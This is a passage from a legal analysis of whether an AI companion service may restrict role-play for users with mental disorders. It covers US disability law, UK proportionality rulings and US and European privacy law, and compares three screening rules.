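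The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) binds governments, so a user cannot sue the company under it. It requires governments to act against disability discrimination by private businesses, and it treats denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. It also guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention takes this to mean that a state may not remove someone's right to make legal decisions because of a mental disorder, so a law imposing Rule A would be hard to defend. Britain and the EU are parties. The United States signed in 2009, but a 2012 Senate vote to ratify the convention fell five votes short.

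## When safety justifies the refusal

A rule that screens out disabled users is lawful under the ADA if safety makes it necessary, and Title III gives a business two ways to show this. The direct threat defence covers danger to other people, while the rule on legitimate safety requirements may also cover danger to the customer. The companion service mainly wants to protect its own users, so the direct threat defence will help it little.

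The company has to prove its defence. In *Campbell v. Universal City Development Partners, Ltd* (2023), Judge Rosenbaum held for the Eleventh Circuit that a customer need only show that they have a disability, that Title III covers the business, and that the business uses a criterion that tends to screen out disabled people. The business must then show that the criterion is necessary, because it knows its own service best.

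### Direct threat

Title III does not require a business to serve someone who poses a direct threat. The regulatory definition, reproduced by the disability research centre ILRU, is "a significant risk to the health or safety of others" that the business cannot eliminate by changing its policies or providing aids such as an interpreter. The business must make an individualized assessment based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. FindLaw's *Direct threat* gives the factors it must consider:

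- the nature, duration and severity of the risk
- the probability that the injury will actually occur
- whether reasonable modifications or aids would reduce the risk

These factors come from *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987). A Florida school board had dismissed Gene Arline, an elementary school teacher, because she kept relapsing with tuberculosis. The Supreme Court held that the Rehabilitation Act protected her and sent the case back for findings about the risk she posed. It took the factors from a brief by the American Medical Association: how the disease spreads, how long the carrier is infectious, how badly others could be harmed, and how likely that is. The Court wanted to protect disabled people from "prejudice, stereotypes, or unfounded fear" without ignoring real risks. Congress used the same approach in the ADA three years later.

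In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), Randon Bragdon, a Maine dentist, would fill the cavity of a patient with HIV only in a hospital. The Supreme Court held that his sincere belief in the danger did not protect him from liability, and that his being a health professional earned him no special deference. Courts must judge the risk by the objective evidence available at the time of the refusal. The views of public health authorities carry special weight, although a professional with a credible scientific basis may disagree with them. Bragdon cited seven dental workers who might have caught HIV at work, but the Court doubted that this was enough because nobody had established how they were infected. It sent the case back, and the appeals court again ruled for the patient.

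The companion service's safety team would be in the dentist's position. Even if it sincerely believes that role-play is dangerous for people with bipolar disorder and has hired a psychiatrist who agrees, a judge would still examine the evidence. A warning from a public health agency would help the company much more.

A low probability of harm can justify a refusal if the harm would be grave. In 1995 the Fourth Circuit let a Maryland hospital stop a trainee neurosurgeon with HIV from operating, although the estimated chance of infecting a patient in one operation was between 1 in 42,000 and 1 in 417,000. However, the danger in that case was to patients and came from the procedures he would have performed.

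Few users of the companion service would meet this test. Someone with schizophrenia who tells the chatbot that he will stab a named neighbour tonight probably would, because the harm is severe and imminent and the evidence is in his own words. Even then, the company would have to consider whether a measure short of closing his account would remove the risk. A diagnosis is much weaker evidence, because serious mental illness is only modestly linked to violence. *Direct Threat under the ADA* (Taylor, Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes the EEOC's guidance as requiring employers to identify the specific behaviour that makes a person with a mental disability dangerous. The guidance does not bind chatbot companies, but a judge applying the Title III factors would probably want the same information.

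### Danger to oneself

Employers have a broader defence because the employment regulation, in Corada's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA*, defines a direct threat as a significant risk of substantial harm to "the individual or others".

The Supreme Court upheld that definition in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Echazabal* (2002). Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery since 1972. When he applied for a job with Chevron itself, a medical examination revealed a liver condition caused by hepatitis C. Chevron's doctors thought exposure to toxins at the refinery would make it worse, though Taylor and colleagues note that his own doctor did not consider the work unsafe. Chevron asked the contractor to move him away from the toxins or remove him, and the contractor laid him off. According to Oyez's *Chevron U.S.A., Inc. v. Echazabal*, the Court unanimously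 deferred to the EEOC's regulation and reasoned that an employer who hired him would be "asking for trouble" under federal workplace safety law.

Neither reason applies easily to a chatbot. The Justice Department, not the EEOC, has authority over Title III, and it limits its definition of "direct threat" to danger to others. Federal workplace safety law protects employees, so it doesn't conflict with serving a customer. The company could reply that the lawsuits over chatbot deaths create a similar conflict. But those lawsuits seek compensation, and the company can also avoid them by making its product safer.

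The Justice Department could try to rewrite its definition, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges would now decide for themselves whether "others" in Title III can include the customer. *Echazabal* remains binding for employers.

Taylor and colleagues found very few rulings on this question outside employment, and those rulings conflict. In *Celano v. Marriott International* (2008), a golf business argued that it did not have to provide an accessible cart because the disabled golfer would be a danger to himself. The federal court in northern California refused to extend *Echazabal* to Title III. In *Class v. Towson University* (2015), the Fourth Circuit let a public university keep a football player off the team after heatstroke and a liver transplant. Taylor and colleagues read that decision as applying *Echazabal* to public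 bodies. It only weakly supports Rule A, because the team doctor had examined the player and judged how dangerous football was for him.

### Legitimate safety requirements

The companion service would do better to argue that its rule is a legitimate safety requirement. The regulation in eCFR's *Specific Requirements* lets a business impose requirements that are necessary for safe operation, provided they rest on "actual risks and not on mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations" about disabled people. It does not specify whose safety counts.

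The Justice Department's examples suggest that the customer's own safety can justify refusing service. Its 1991 guidance, reproduced on Corada, mentions height requirements for some amusement rides and a swimming test for a rafting trip, both of which mainly protect the person taking part. The law firm Marshall Dennehey reports that the court in *Campbell* accepted that a criterion can be "necessary" to prevent a direct threat to the rider himself.

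The main objection is that this reading could undermine the direct threat defence's limit to danger to others, which Congress and the Justice Department set. Under this reading, a business might be able to exclude disabled people for their own good simply by calling the exclusion a safety requirement.

The two provisions fit together better if a safety requirement must test something everyone needs to take part safely. For example, a rafting company would turn away anyone who cannot swim, whether or not the reason is a disability, but would not turn away everyone with epilepsy. No court seems to have established this distinction for online services, but it follows the Justice Department's examples and would favour a rule about what is happening in a chat over a rule about diagnoses.

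A Florida case shows how much evidence a business needs to refuse a customer on safety grounds. Dylan Campbell, who was born with one hand, queued with his son for a water coaster at Universal's Volcano Bay park, and staff told him that riders needed two natural hands. Universal's own draft chart would have let him ride, but the manufacturer objected that prosthetic limbs might come off, although Campbell did not use one. Universal conceded that the hazard analyses had found no specific risk for people with limb differences, but argued that Florida law obliged it to follow the manufacturer's rules. Judge Rosenbaum rejected that argument because it would let a state override the ADA by requiring discrimination. She sent the case back for Universal to show that the rule was necessary for some other reason.

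If a state ordered the companion service to adopt Rule A, obeying the order would not be a sufficient defence in the Eleventh Circuit. The ADA also forbids a business to discriminate through contractual arrangements, so if the service bought Rule B's software from a supplier, it would still have to justify the software's criteria.

George Matheis's case is even closer to Rule A. According to the Third Circuit, Matheis, a retired police officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, had safely donated blood plasma about 90 times in 11 months at a centre run by CSL Plasma. The centre barred him when he arrived with a new service dog. Its policy excluded anyone who used a service animal for anxiety or was prescribed more than two daily anxiety medicines. According to the law firm FordHarrison, CSL took the dog as a sign that his condition was too severe for him to donate safely. CSL wanted a doctor's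 letter saying he did not need the dog.

The trial court found the policy reasonable, but the appeals court reversed. According to Justia's summary, *Matheis, Jr. v. CSL Plasma Inc* (2019), the court held that the blanket ban violated the ADA because a business needs evidence of actual risks before it refuses a service animal. CSL had treated a sign of psychiatric status as proof of danger, despite 90 uneventful donations. The teacher with bipolar disorder has a similar record if she has used the companion service for years without trouble, and Rule A takes no account of it.

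Other parts of the regulation rule out two likely compromises. The company may not charge the teacher for the human review that her safety supposedly requires, because a business may not pass on to disabled customers the cost of treating them equally. It also may not refer her to a therapist instead of serving her. The regulation allows referrals when a person wants something outside the business's speciality and the business would refer a non-disabled person in the same way, but the teacher wants role-play, which the company sells.

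### Universities and suicidal students

Universities have the most experience excluding people for their own protection. Many have put students on involuntary leave after a suicide attempt or talk of suicide, partly to protect them and partly because they feared being sued if a student died on campus.

Until 2011 the civil rights office of the US Department of Education let colleges treat a risk of suicide as a direct threat if they assessed the student individually and showed a high probability of substantial harm. That year a new Justice Department regulation took effect for public bodies, including state universities. The rule (eCFR, *Direct threat*) covers a person who endangers "others". The civil rights office then stopped accepting danger to oneself as a direct threat and explained the change mainly in letters about individual complaints. Colleges may still enforce rules of conduct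 that they apply to every student.

The Justice Department took a similar position with universities. In 2015 Quinnipiac University in Connecticut agreed to pay more than $32,000 over a student with depression whom it had placed on mandatory leave. The department said the university had refused to let her finish her courses while living off campus. In 2018 Northern Michigan University agreed to pay $173,500 to four students. It had told students that they could face discipline for discussing suicidal thoughts with other students.

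In May 2018 a student group and several individuals brought a class action against Stanford, alleging that it pressured students hospitalized after suicidal behaviour to leave campus and their housing. Under a 2019 settlement, Stanford adopted a policy that requires an individualized assessment in each case. Stanford must first consider accommodations that would let the student stay.

Elis for Rachael, a group formed after a first-year student's suicide, sued Yale in November 2022, alleging that it pushed students with mental health problems to withdraw, cut them off from campus life and made it hard to return. Within weeks, Yale eased its insurance and return rules. The August 2023 settlement also gave students the right to request part-time study for urgent medical needs.

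Both cases settled, so neither court decided whether a private university may exclude a student for the student's own safety. The settlements still allowed involuntary leave, but mainly required the universities to look for ways to keep a student enrolled before removing them. A company following the same approach would look for a safer version of the feature before withholding it.

A court might forgive more haste from an AI company than from a university, because losing role-play is far less serious than losing a term at university, along with housing and friends. But a university can have a clinician talk to the student, and it offers the student care. In both settings, the threat of exclusion gives people a reason to hide their symptoms.

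### Britain's proportionality test

British law does not distinguish danger to others from danger to oneself. The Disability Discrimination Act 1995 allowed a service provider to refuse a disabled person if the provider reasonably believed this was necessary to avoid endangering anyone's health or safety, expressly including the disabled person's own. The Equality Act 2010 replaced that defence with a general test of whether the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

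The UK Supreme Court explained the test in *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities* (2015), in which a housing association wanted to evict a man with a severe stress disorder. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right. The measure must be rationally connected to that aim and go no further than necessary, and its benefits must outweigh its effect on the person. The housing association had to prove all of this.

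Protecting users from psychosis is clearly a legitimate aim, so the first step of the company's defence would be easier in London than in Boston. The harder step would be showing that the exclusion is necessary. In 2024 the High Court upheld a ruling against the University of Bristol, which had marked down a physics student with severe social anxiety for failing to take part in oral assessments. She took her own life in 2018. The university was entitled to test her knowledge, but it could have done so in another way. A company that could make its chatbot stop endorsing delusions, but excludes people with schizophrenia instead, would be open to the same criticism.

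### The company's best case

The company's strongest argument is that role-play itself creates the risk. A user who comes to think the character is real has that belief confirmed in every session. The company could argue that no modification removes this risk, since a chatbot that kept interrupting the story to question the user would no longer offer role-play. Warnings may not work either, because people in a psychotic episode often do not recognise it. And because people can lose a job, a marriage or their life to such an episode, even a small probability of one might count as significant.

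This argument is serious, but the evidence does not yet support it. The hospital records do not show that a diagnosis raises the risk, let alone that role-play is more dangerous than ordinary chat. The company could also try to make the role-play safer without removing it, by checking the chatbot's replies before sending them, preventing the feature from storing delusional claims, or limiting long sessions.

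A good study would therefore compare people with the same disorder who use the original feature, a modified version, or ordinary chat without role-play, and count their relapses and hospital stays over months. If the modified version did no more harm than ordinary chat, it would be a reasonable modification and the ban would be unnecessary. If people kept relapsing on it, the claim that no modification works would finally have support. The study should also report results separately for participants who were well when they joined and those who were not. If the feature harmed only people in a current episode, a rule covering the teacher would still be too broad.

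Such a study is feasible if the effect is large. If 20% of patients relapse in a year without the feature and 30% relapse with it, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the feature raised the rate only to 22%, they would need about 6,500. Proving a small effect might take years, and in the meantime a court would have to decide whether a plausible risk is an actual one. The regulation rules out "mere speculation", which suggests that a company would need at least some data on the people excluded.

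### The three rules

The table gives the likely result of each defence, assuming that the law covers the service.

| | Direct threat | Legitimate safety requirement | Proportionality in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Fails, because it concerns danger to users and assesses nobody | Probably fails without new evidence | Not available if the rule is direct discrimination |
| Rule B | Fails, for the same reasons | Probably fails, because most flags are wrong | Weak while the company could change the chatbot |
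| Rule C | Succeeds for credible threats to others | The best prospect of the three | Good if pauses are short and users can object |

Rule A would be slightly easier to defend if the company accepted a psychiatrist's letter, which would provide the individual assessment the rule lacks. But the customer would still have to disprove a danger presumed from her diagnosis, even though Title III puts that burden on the business. Even for guns, the judge in *Rose* thought such a presumption might work only if prosecutors still had to prove their case.

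Rule B does not make an individualized assessment of risk, even if the company claims it does because the software reads each person's messages. The software estimates whether someone has a disorder, but the ADA's factors are how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and what would reduce it. With a positive predictive value of 6%, the estimate is poor evidence even of the disorder.

Rule C's threat signs are easy to defend, but its delusion signs have to qualify as a safety requirement. Like the rafting company's swimming test, they apply to everyone, to Allan Brooks as much as to a user with schizophrenia. The AI company would still need evidence that pausing a chat protects people. It could get some by comparing users whose chats it pauses with users whose chatbot stays in the conversation and questions the belief. If questioning works as well, the pause is unnecessary and the company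 would lose its defence for it.

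## What privacy law allows a provider to ask, infer and keep

A company needs information about people's psychiatric status before it can restrict them on that basis. Under Rule A the companion service asks for it at sign-up, and under Rule B its software infers it from messages. Rule C requires no conclusion about anyone's health, but the software still has to read what users write about their own minds. Privacy law governs these practices, as well as who else sees the information, how long the company keeps it and whether the user can have it deleted. In most of the United States a company may ask almost anything if it is honest about what it does with the answers. Washington State requires much more. European law prohibits the use of health data, with some exceptions.

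### Why HIPAA seldom applies

The best-known American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), has a Privacy Rule under which an organisation may use or disclose a patient's health information only with the patient's written authorization or where the rule expressly allows it. But HIPAA binds only health plans, clearinghouses that process medical claims, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' information for them. It therefore protects the sentence "I have bipolar disorder" if the teacher types it into her clinic's website, but not if she types it to her AI companion.

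Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) write in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* that a hospital that predicts suicide from its patients' records has to follow HIPAA, while a social network such as Facebook that predicts it from posts generally does not.

The companion service would come under HIPAA if, for example, a psychiatric hospital bought it for patients going home and the company handled their information on the hospital's behalf. The company would then be a business associate, and its contract would limit what it could do with the records. It could not look through them to decide whom to exclude from its consumer product.

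When users supply the records themselves, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the company's. This is the case if the teacher pastes a discharge summary into a chat or sends the company her psychiatrist's letter to request an exception to Rule A.

Celedonia and colleagues want to close this gap by treating such companies as "information fiduciaries", an idea from the law professor Jack Balkin. A company would then owe its users duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, much as a doctor does. Rule B would be hard to reconcile with a duty of loyalty, because the company would be using what people confided in a companion to take the companion away, partly to protect itself from lawsuits. No federal law imposes such a duty on chatbot companies.

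### Checking gun buyers without their diagnoses

The gun ban is a model of a restriction that uses very little data. Some officials thought HIPAA was partly why states' reports to the background-check database had gaps, so in 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services added an exception to the Privacy Rule. Its notice in the Federal Register (2016) explains that most of these records come from courts, which HIPAA doesn't bind, so the change mattered only for a few health agencies.

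The exception allows reports from bodies that order commitments or make the other disqualifying decisions, and from those that collect such records for a state. It gives ordinary psychiatrists no new permission to report. The department kept the exception narrow because many commenters feared that reporting would discourage patients from seeking care. The reporting body may not send a diagnosis or any other clinical information. The minimum entry is a name, date of birth, sex, and codes for the legal ground, the reporting agency and the underlying record.

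The gun dealer learns even less. The dealer submits the buyer's details, and the system shows whether the sale may go ahead, must wait or cannot happen. It does not give the reason, so the dealer cannot tell a person with an old commitment from a fugitive. Officials may not use the database for general law enforcement.

The gun check can hide the reason for a refusal because there are many possible reasons. If the companion service had an outside body answer "yes" or "no" for each applicant, and the only ground for withholding role-play were a disorder that can involve psychosis, a "no" would reveal the disorder.

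The company would also struggle to find anyone to supply the answers. The 2016 exception covers only reports to the gun database, so a clinic would need each patient's written authorization to answer the company. That database records decisions that a court or another authority has already made, but nobody has officially decided whether the teacher is safe with a role-play chatbot.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has punished

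The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator for companies outside HIPAA, and it acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known health data cases involve companies that promised privacy and then gave advertisers what people had told them.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, is the closest to Rule A, because it too collected mental health information through a sign-up questionnaire, including whether people had felt depressed or suicidal. According to the FTC, it promised to keep this information private and then shared it with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds. The FTC's final order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and requires express consent before it gives personal information to certain other companies for any purpose. BetterHelp must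 also tell those companies to delete what they received, and follow a schedule that limits how long it keeps health data.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid $1.5 million in the same year after the FTC alleged that it had told Facebook, Google and others about users' medicines and conditions. The penalty came under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. A role-play service would probably fall outside that rule unless it began collecting health records or readings from other sources. Cerebral, which sells online psychiatric care, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million over similar sharing. It had also mailed postcards, without envelopes, whose wording seemed to reveal patients' treatment.

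None of these companies got into trouble for using honestly collected answers to turn people away. If the companion service tells applicants exactly why it is asking and keeps the answers from advertisers, Rule A would probably satisfy the FTC, whether or not it complies with disability law. The company would also need to avoid indirect leaks, because an advertising tracker on the page telling users they do not qualify for role-play would reveal almost as much as their questionnaire answers.

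Rule B is more exposed because of the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which did not involve health. Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent customers and told some to leave. In December 2023 the FTC called this unfair and barred Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years. It objected that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or taken reasonable steps to protect people who were wrongly flagged. Software that wrongly flags sixteen users for every one it flags correctly is open to the same complaint. The harm is milder, since nobody is searched in a shop, and the provider could argue that losing one feature is not the "substantial injury" that unfairness requires.

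Users cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves, but the agency is examining companion services. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain, among other things, how they use and share what people say to their chatbots.

### Washington, Nevada and California

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) is the strictest American law on the subject. It protects information that a company can link to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This covers diagnoses, medication and symptoms, as well as anything about health that a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. If Rule B's software labels a user "probable psychotic disorder" based on their stories about dragons, the label is health data even though the stories are not.

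The act defines collecting as broadly as it defines health data. A company collects health data if it infers, derives or otherwise processes the data in any manner, so software that draws a conclusion about someone's health has collected health data even if it immediately discards the conclusion.

A company may collect health data only with consent, or as necessary to provide a product the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The company must make a separate, clear request that states what data it will collect and exactly how it will use that data.

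This honesty defeats Rule A. The sign-up page would have to explain that the company will use the answer to withhold role-play from people with certain disorders, so every applicant would know how to answer to avoid the restriction.

Under Rule B, the company must similarly ask every user for permission to analyse their conversations for signs of mental disorder. Some users will refuse, and the company must then decide whether to let them use role-play unscreened. The act forbids a company to make a product conditional on permission to *sell* health data but has no such provision for permission to collect them, which suggests that the company may turn away users who decline. But the act also requires consent to be "freely given" and voluntary, and a judge might doubt that a lonely user had much choice if refusing meant losing the companion.

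The company could argue that it does not need consent because screening is necessary to provide role-play safely. This argument is weak for Rule B, because the product works without inferring who is ill. It is stronger for Rule C, because checking the ongoing conversation is closer to being part of the feature.

The deletion right creates a different problem for Rules A and B. A Washington user can withdraw consent and demand deletion. The company then has 45 days to comply, with one possible extension, and up to six months to delete backups. It must also tell everyone it shared the data with to delete it. Suppose the teacher answers Rule A's question truthfully, loses the feature and then demands deletion. The company no longer holds the only information that justified excluding her. It could ask again, but the act forbids it to "unlawfully discriminate" against people for using their rights,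 and it is unclear how far the word "unlawfully" narrows that ban.

Threats are easier to handle because the act allows a company to use health data to prevent or respond to harassment, fraud and anything illegal under state or federal law, as long as it can prove that the exemption applies. The exemption would cover a user who threatens to stab a neighbour. A user who says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts has done nothing illegal, so the exemption does not cover the delusion signs on Rule C's list.

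Washington is also unusual in letting users sue. A breach of the act counts as a breach of the state's consumer protection law, under which a judge can triple the damages up to $25,000. The user must show an injury to business or property, and distress alone does not qualify. A user who pays monthly for role-play has an obvious loss when the company withdraws it, but a free user may have none.

Nevada passed a similar act in 2023 without the right to sue. Its definition is narrower, covering only information that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. Rule B uses information this way by design. Under Rule C, the company uses a message to decide whether to pause a chat, and could plausibly say that it never identified anyone's health status.

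California's general privacy law makes a similar distinction. It treats health information as "sensitive", but users can limit its use only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about them. Rule B has that purpose, so the right would apply, though the company could rely on exceptions, such as one for protecting people's physical safety. Californians can also demand to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, so the novelist could find out that she had been labelled. Since January 2026 the state's regulations have required businesses to assess the risks of processing sensitive information. Users can sue only over data breaches, and public authorities enforce the rest.

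A separate California statute treats apps that market themselves as mental health services much like doctors. They have confidentiality duties, and patients can sue them over leaks. The statute does not cover the companion service while it markets itself as offering stories and companionship, but would if it began to promise relief from anxiety.

Chatbot statutes add little here. Utah bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, with a few exceptions. California and New York require companion services to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, which means processing some health data, but neither state requires companies to keep a list of those users.

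### What counts as health data in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs nearly all use of personal information. Article 9 prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Britain kept almost the same text after leaving the EU. A person who answers Rule A's question is plainly giving health data. Whether Rule B's guesses also count as health data depends on three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

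In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to publish their partners' names online. It held that the names counted as sensitive data because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Facebook's tracking of people on other websites, some of which dealt with sensitive subjects. The Court held that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is wrong or the company did not set out to obtain it. The novelist whom Rule B wrongly marks as psychotic therefore has the same protection as a user who is ill.

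In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a rival sued him over how he handled customers' data. A customer may be buying for a relative, so an order shows only that the buyer probably needs the medicine. The Court held that this probability was enough for the order to count as health data. It also let the rival sue, so a competing chatbot company might be able to challenge Rule B in a German court.

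The company could hardly argue in court that a 6% chance is too low to reveal anything about a person while using the flag as a reason to restrict them.

British courts do not have to follow these rulings because they came after Brexit. In its guidance, the UK regulator considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. That approach would still cover Rule B, but it leaves more room for Rule C, where the company acts on what someone wrote without trying to decide whether they are ill.

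### Consent and emergencies

A chatbot company would normally rely on the exception for explicit consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, specific and informed, and a person must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. When authorities judge whether consent was free, they look closely at whether the company made the service conditional on data it did not need. In the Meta case, the Court said that users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service altogether, and that a company could offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

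Rule A does badly on this test. A user with schizophrenia loses role-play whether they answer truthfully or decline to answer. The company would reply that they can still use the ordinary chatbot, but that is hardly equivalent for someone who came for a long-running story with a character who remembers them. The outcome then depends on whether the company needs the answer, and its evidence has the same gap as it would in an American disability case.

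Consent to Rule C is easier to regard as freely given, because agreeing to it excludes nobody and most people who agree will never see a pause. Users must also understand what they are agreeing to, and someone already in an episode may not, so the company should ask for consent when people first switch the feature on.

Companies sometimes hope to rely on the "vital interests" exception, which allows the use of health data to protect someone's life only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If the student types that she has taken an overdose and then stops replying, the company can give her details to an ambulance service. The exception does not cover routine screening, because nearly all users, including many with psychosis, are capable of consenting.

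Britain also has a safeguarding exception, which allows an organisation to use health data without consent to protect an adult at risk from physical, mental or emotional harm. The public interest must be substantial, and asking for consent must be impossible, unreasonable or counterproductive. The organisation also needs reasonable cause to suspect that the adult has care needs and cannot protect themselves because of them. A company might have reasonable cause after reading a frightening conversation, but it would not have it for asking 10 million people about their diagnoses.

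### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is based on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a specific law that allows it, and must provide safeguards such as a chance to contest the result before a person.

A decision can still count as automated when a member of staff has the final say. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the companion service buys its Rule B software from a supplier, and its reviewers accept nearly every score, both companies may be making automated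 decisions.

Whether losing role-play is significant enough is open to argument. The usual examples of a significant effect are refusals of credit or a job. But a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet began when a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had actually used her data. A companion subscription costs about as much and may matter more to the person who loses it. A one-evening pause under Rule C would probably not qualify.

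The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of Article 22 but kept the strict rule for significant decisions that rely on special category data.

A company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk, which under the GDPR includes large-scale use of health data. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out how the company will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the company must consult its regulator before it begins. For Rule B, the company would have to record that about 94% of flags will be wrong and explain why it wants to proceed. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and users can claim compensation, including for distress.

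### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The changes are not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Negotiations between them can start only after that.

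The parts that matter most for Rules A and B look likely to survive. Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission considered changing the definition of special category data but left it alone in its published proposal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states have also refused to narrow the definition of personal data.

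The package does contain a new exception for sensitive data in AI systems. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, limits it to sensitive data that end up in a system incidentally, when the company does not need them and has tried to keep them out. The draft excludes health data that users type into prompts. The exception would also not apply to Rule B, for which the company needs sensitive data.

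Another clause has drawn more criticism. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the October text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. noyb is a campaign group that litigates against technology companies, and its reading is the most pessimistic available. But the clause appears to concern the general legal basis that all processing needs. A company handling health data also needs an Article 9 exception, so the clause would not by itself legalise Rule B.

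The May draft would also clarify that a company may automate a decision that a human could have made. Its explanation of that change doesn't mention lifting the stricter conditions for decisions based on health data. The final text could differ on any of these points, and a company planning a European launch in 2027 should check it.

### Facebook's suicide detection in Europe

In 2017, Facebook announced software that looked for posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing suicidal thoughts (Rosen, 2017, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*). Its signals included comments such as "Are you ok?" Trained reviewers could then send the person support or contact the emergency services. In one month, the software contributed to more than 100 checks on people's welfare. Facebook was extending it worldwide, except to the EU.

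Facebook chose not to launch the tool in the EU. Rosen would not tell reporters why, beyond mentioning "sensitivities", according to Fortune (2017). A data protection lawyer told VICE News that software which concludes that someone is depressed would need that person's explicit consent in Europe. Celedonia and colleagues also blame the consent requirement, but they overstate the case by describing the tool as banned in the EU. When Facebook made its choice, the GDPR was still six months from taking effect and older European rules on health data applied.

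The discussions with regulators became more public in 2020. Facebook, which owns Instagram, was using software in Europe to find graphic images of self-harm, but not its more sophisticated tools. Instagram's head of policy for Europe said there were questions about whether the GDPR allowed the more sophisticated tools, because they might amount to a judgment on someone's mental health. The Irish regulator said it had "strongly cautioned" Facebook about its safeguards (GDPR.Report, 2020).

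That November, Facebook began using a partial version of the technology in the EU. The software made posts that probably broke the company's rules on suicide and self-harm less visible, and removed those it classified with high confidence, but it did not send them to human reviewers who could offer help (Facebook, 2020). The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* reports the company's explanation that, in a few cases, a reviewer would have to assess whether to send someone support, which regulators might see as a mental health assessment. Britain got the full version in April 2022, after talks with its health department and data protection regulator, according to an update to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). By then, the EU was the only exception.

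In effect, Facebook launched the part of its system that judged posts in Europe and held back the part that judged people, which is roughly the difference between Rule C and Rule B. Software could remove a European teenager's post about self-harm, while a teenager in Canada might get a message from someone trained to help. Facebook has not published figures that would show whether Europeans came to more harm as a result. No court ruled on the tool, so the episode shows how cautious Facebook and its regulator were, and the law may allow more.

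### Running Rule C without a file on the user

The table sets out how the three rules fare, assuming that the companion service is an ordinary consumer product.

| Law | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| FTC | Lawful if the company is honest and shares nothing with advertisers | Risk of an unfairness claim over false positives | Low risk |
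| Washington | Needs separate consent, and users can have the answer deleted | Needs separate consent to the inference | Delusion signs probably need consent, threats do not |
| Nevada | Needs consent | Needs consent | Arguably outside the act |
| California | Notice, risk assessment, and access and deletion rights | The same, and users can limit the use of inferences | Fewer duties, because the company infers no characteristics |
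| EU and UK | Explicit consent, which may not be free | Explicit consent, an impact assessment and probably the rules on automated decisions | Explicit consent is the safe course, and short pauses probably avoid Article 22 |

Rule C can work with almost no stored data. When a user switches on role-play, the company explains the check, publishes the list of signs and asks for consent separately from its terms of use. The software then compares the current chat with the list. If it finds a match, it pauses role-play, shows the user the sign and the matching message, and offers a human review. A reviewer reads the chat only if the user objects or the message looks like a credible threat.

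The company has to store when the pause ends, or the user could get round it by signing in on another device, but it does not have to store the reason. If it uses the same timer for other interruptions, such as breaks after very long sessions, the entry does not reveal whether the pause concerned the user's mental state, just as a refused gun sale does not reveal which ground for refusal applied. The company can delete the entry when the pause ends. To check how well the list works, it can count how often each sign triggers a pause and how often reviewers reverse one, without recording whose chats they were.

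This does not take Rule C outside privacy law, because both Washington's act and the GDPR cover data that a company processes for only a moment. But there is much less for a hacker to steal or an employee to browse, and less for a lawyer to demand. HIPAA does not protect a chatbot company's files, and courts can order companies to hand them over, as a San Francisco judge did with the chat logs of the man accused of stalking. A stored label reading "probable psychotic disorder" could turn up in a custody dispute years later, when nobody can explain how the software reached it.

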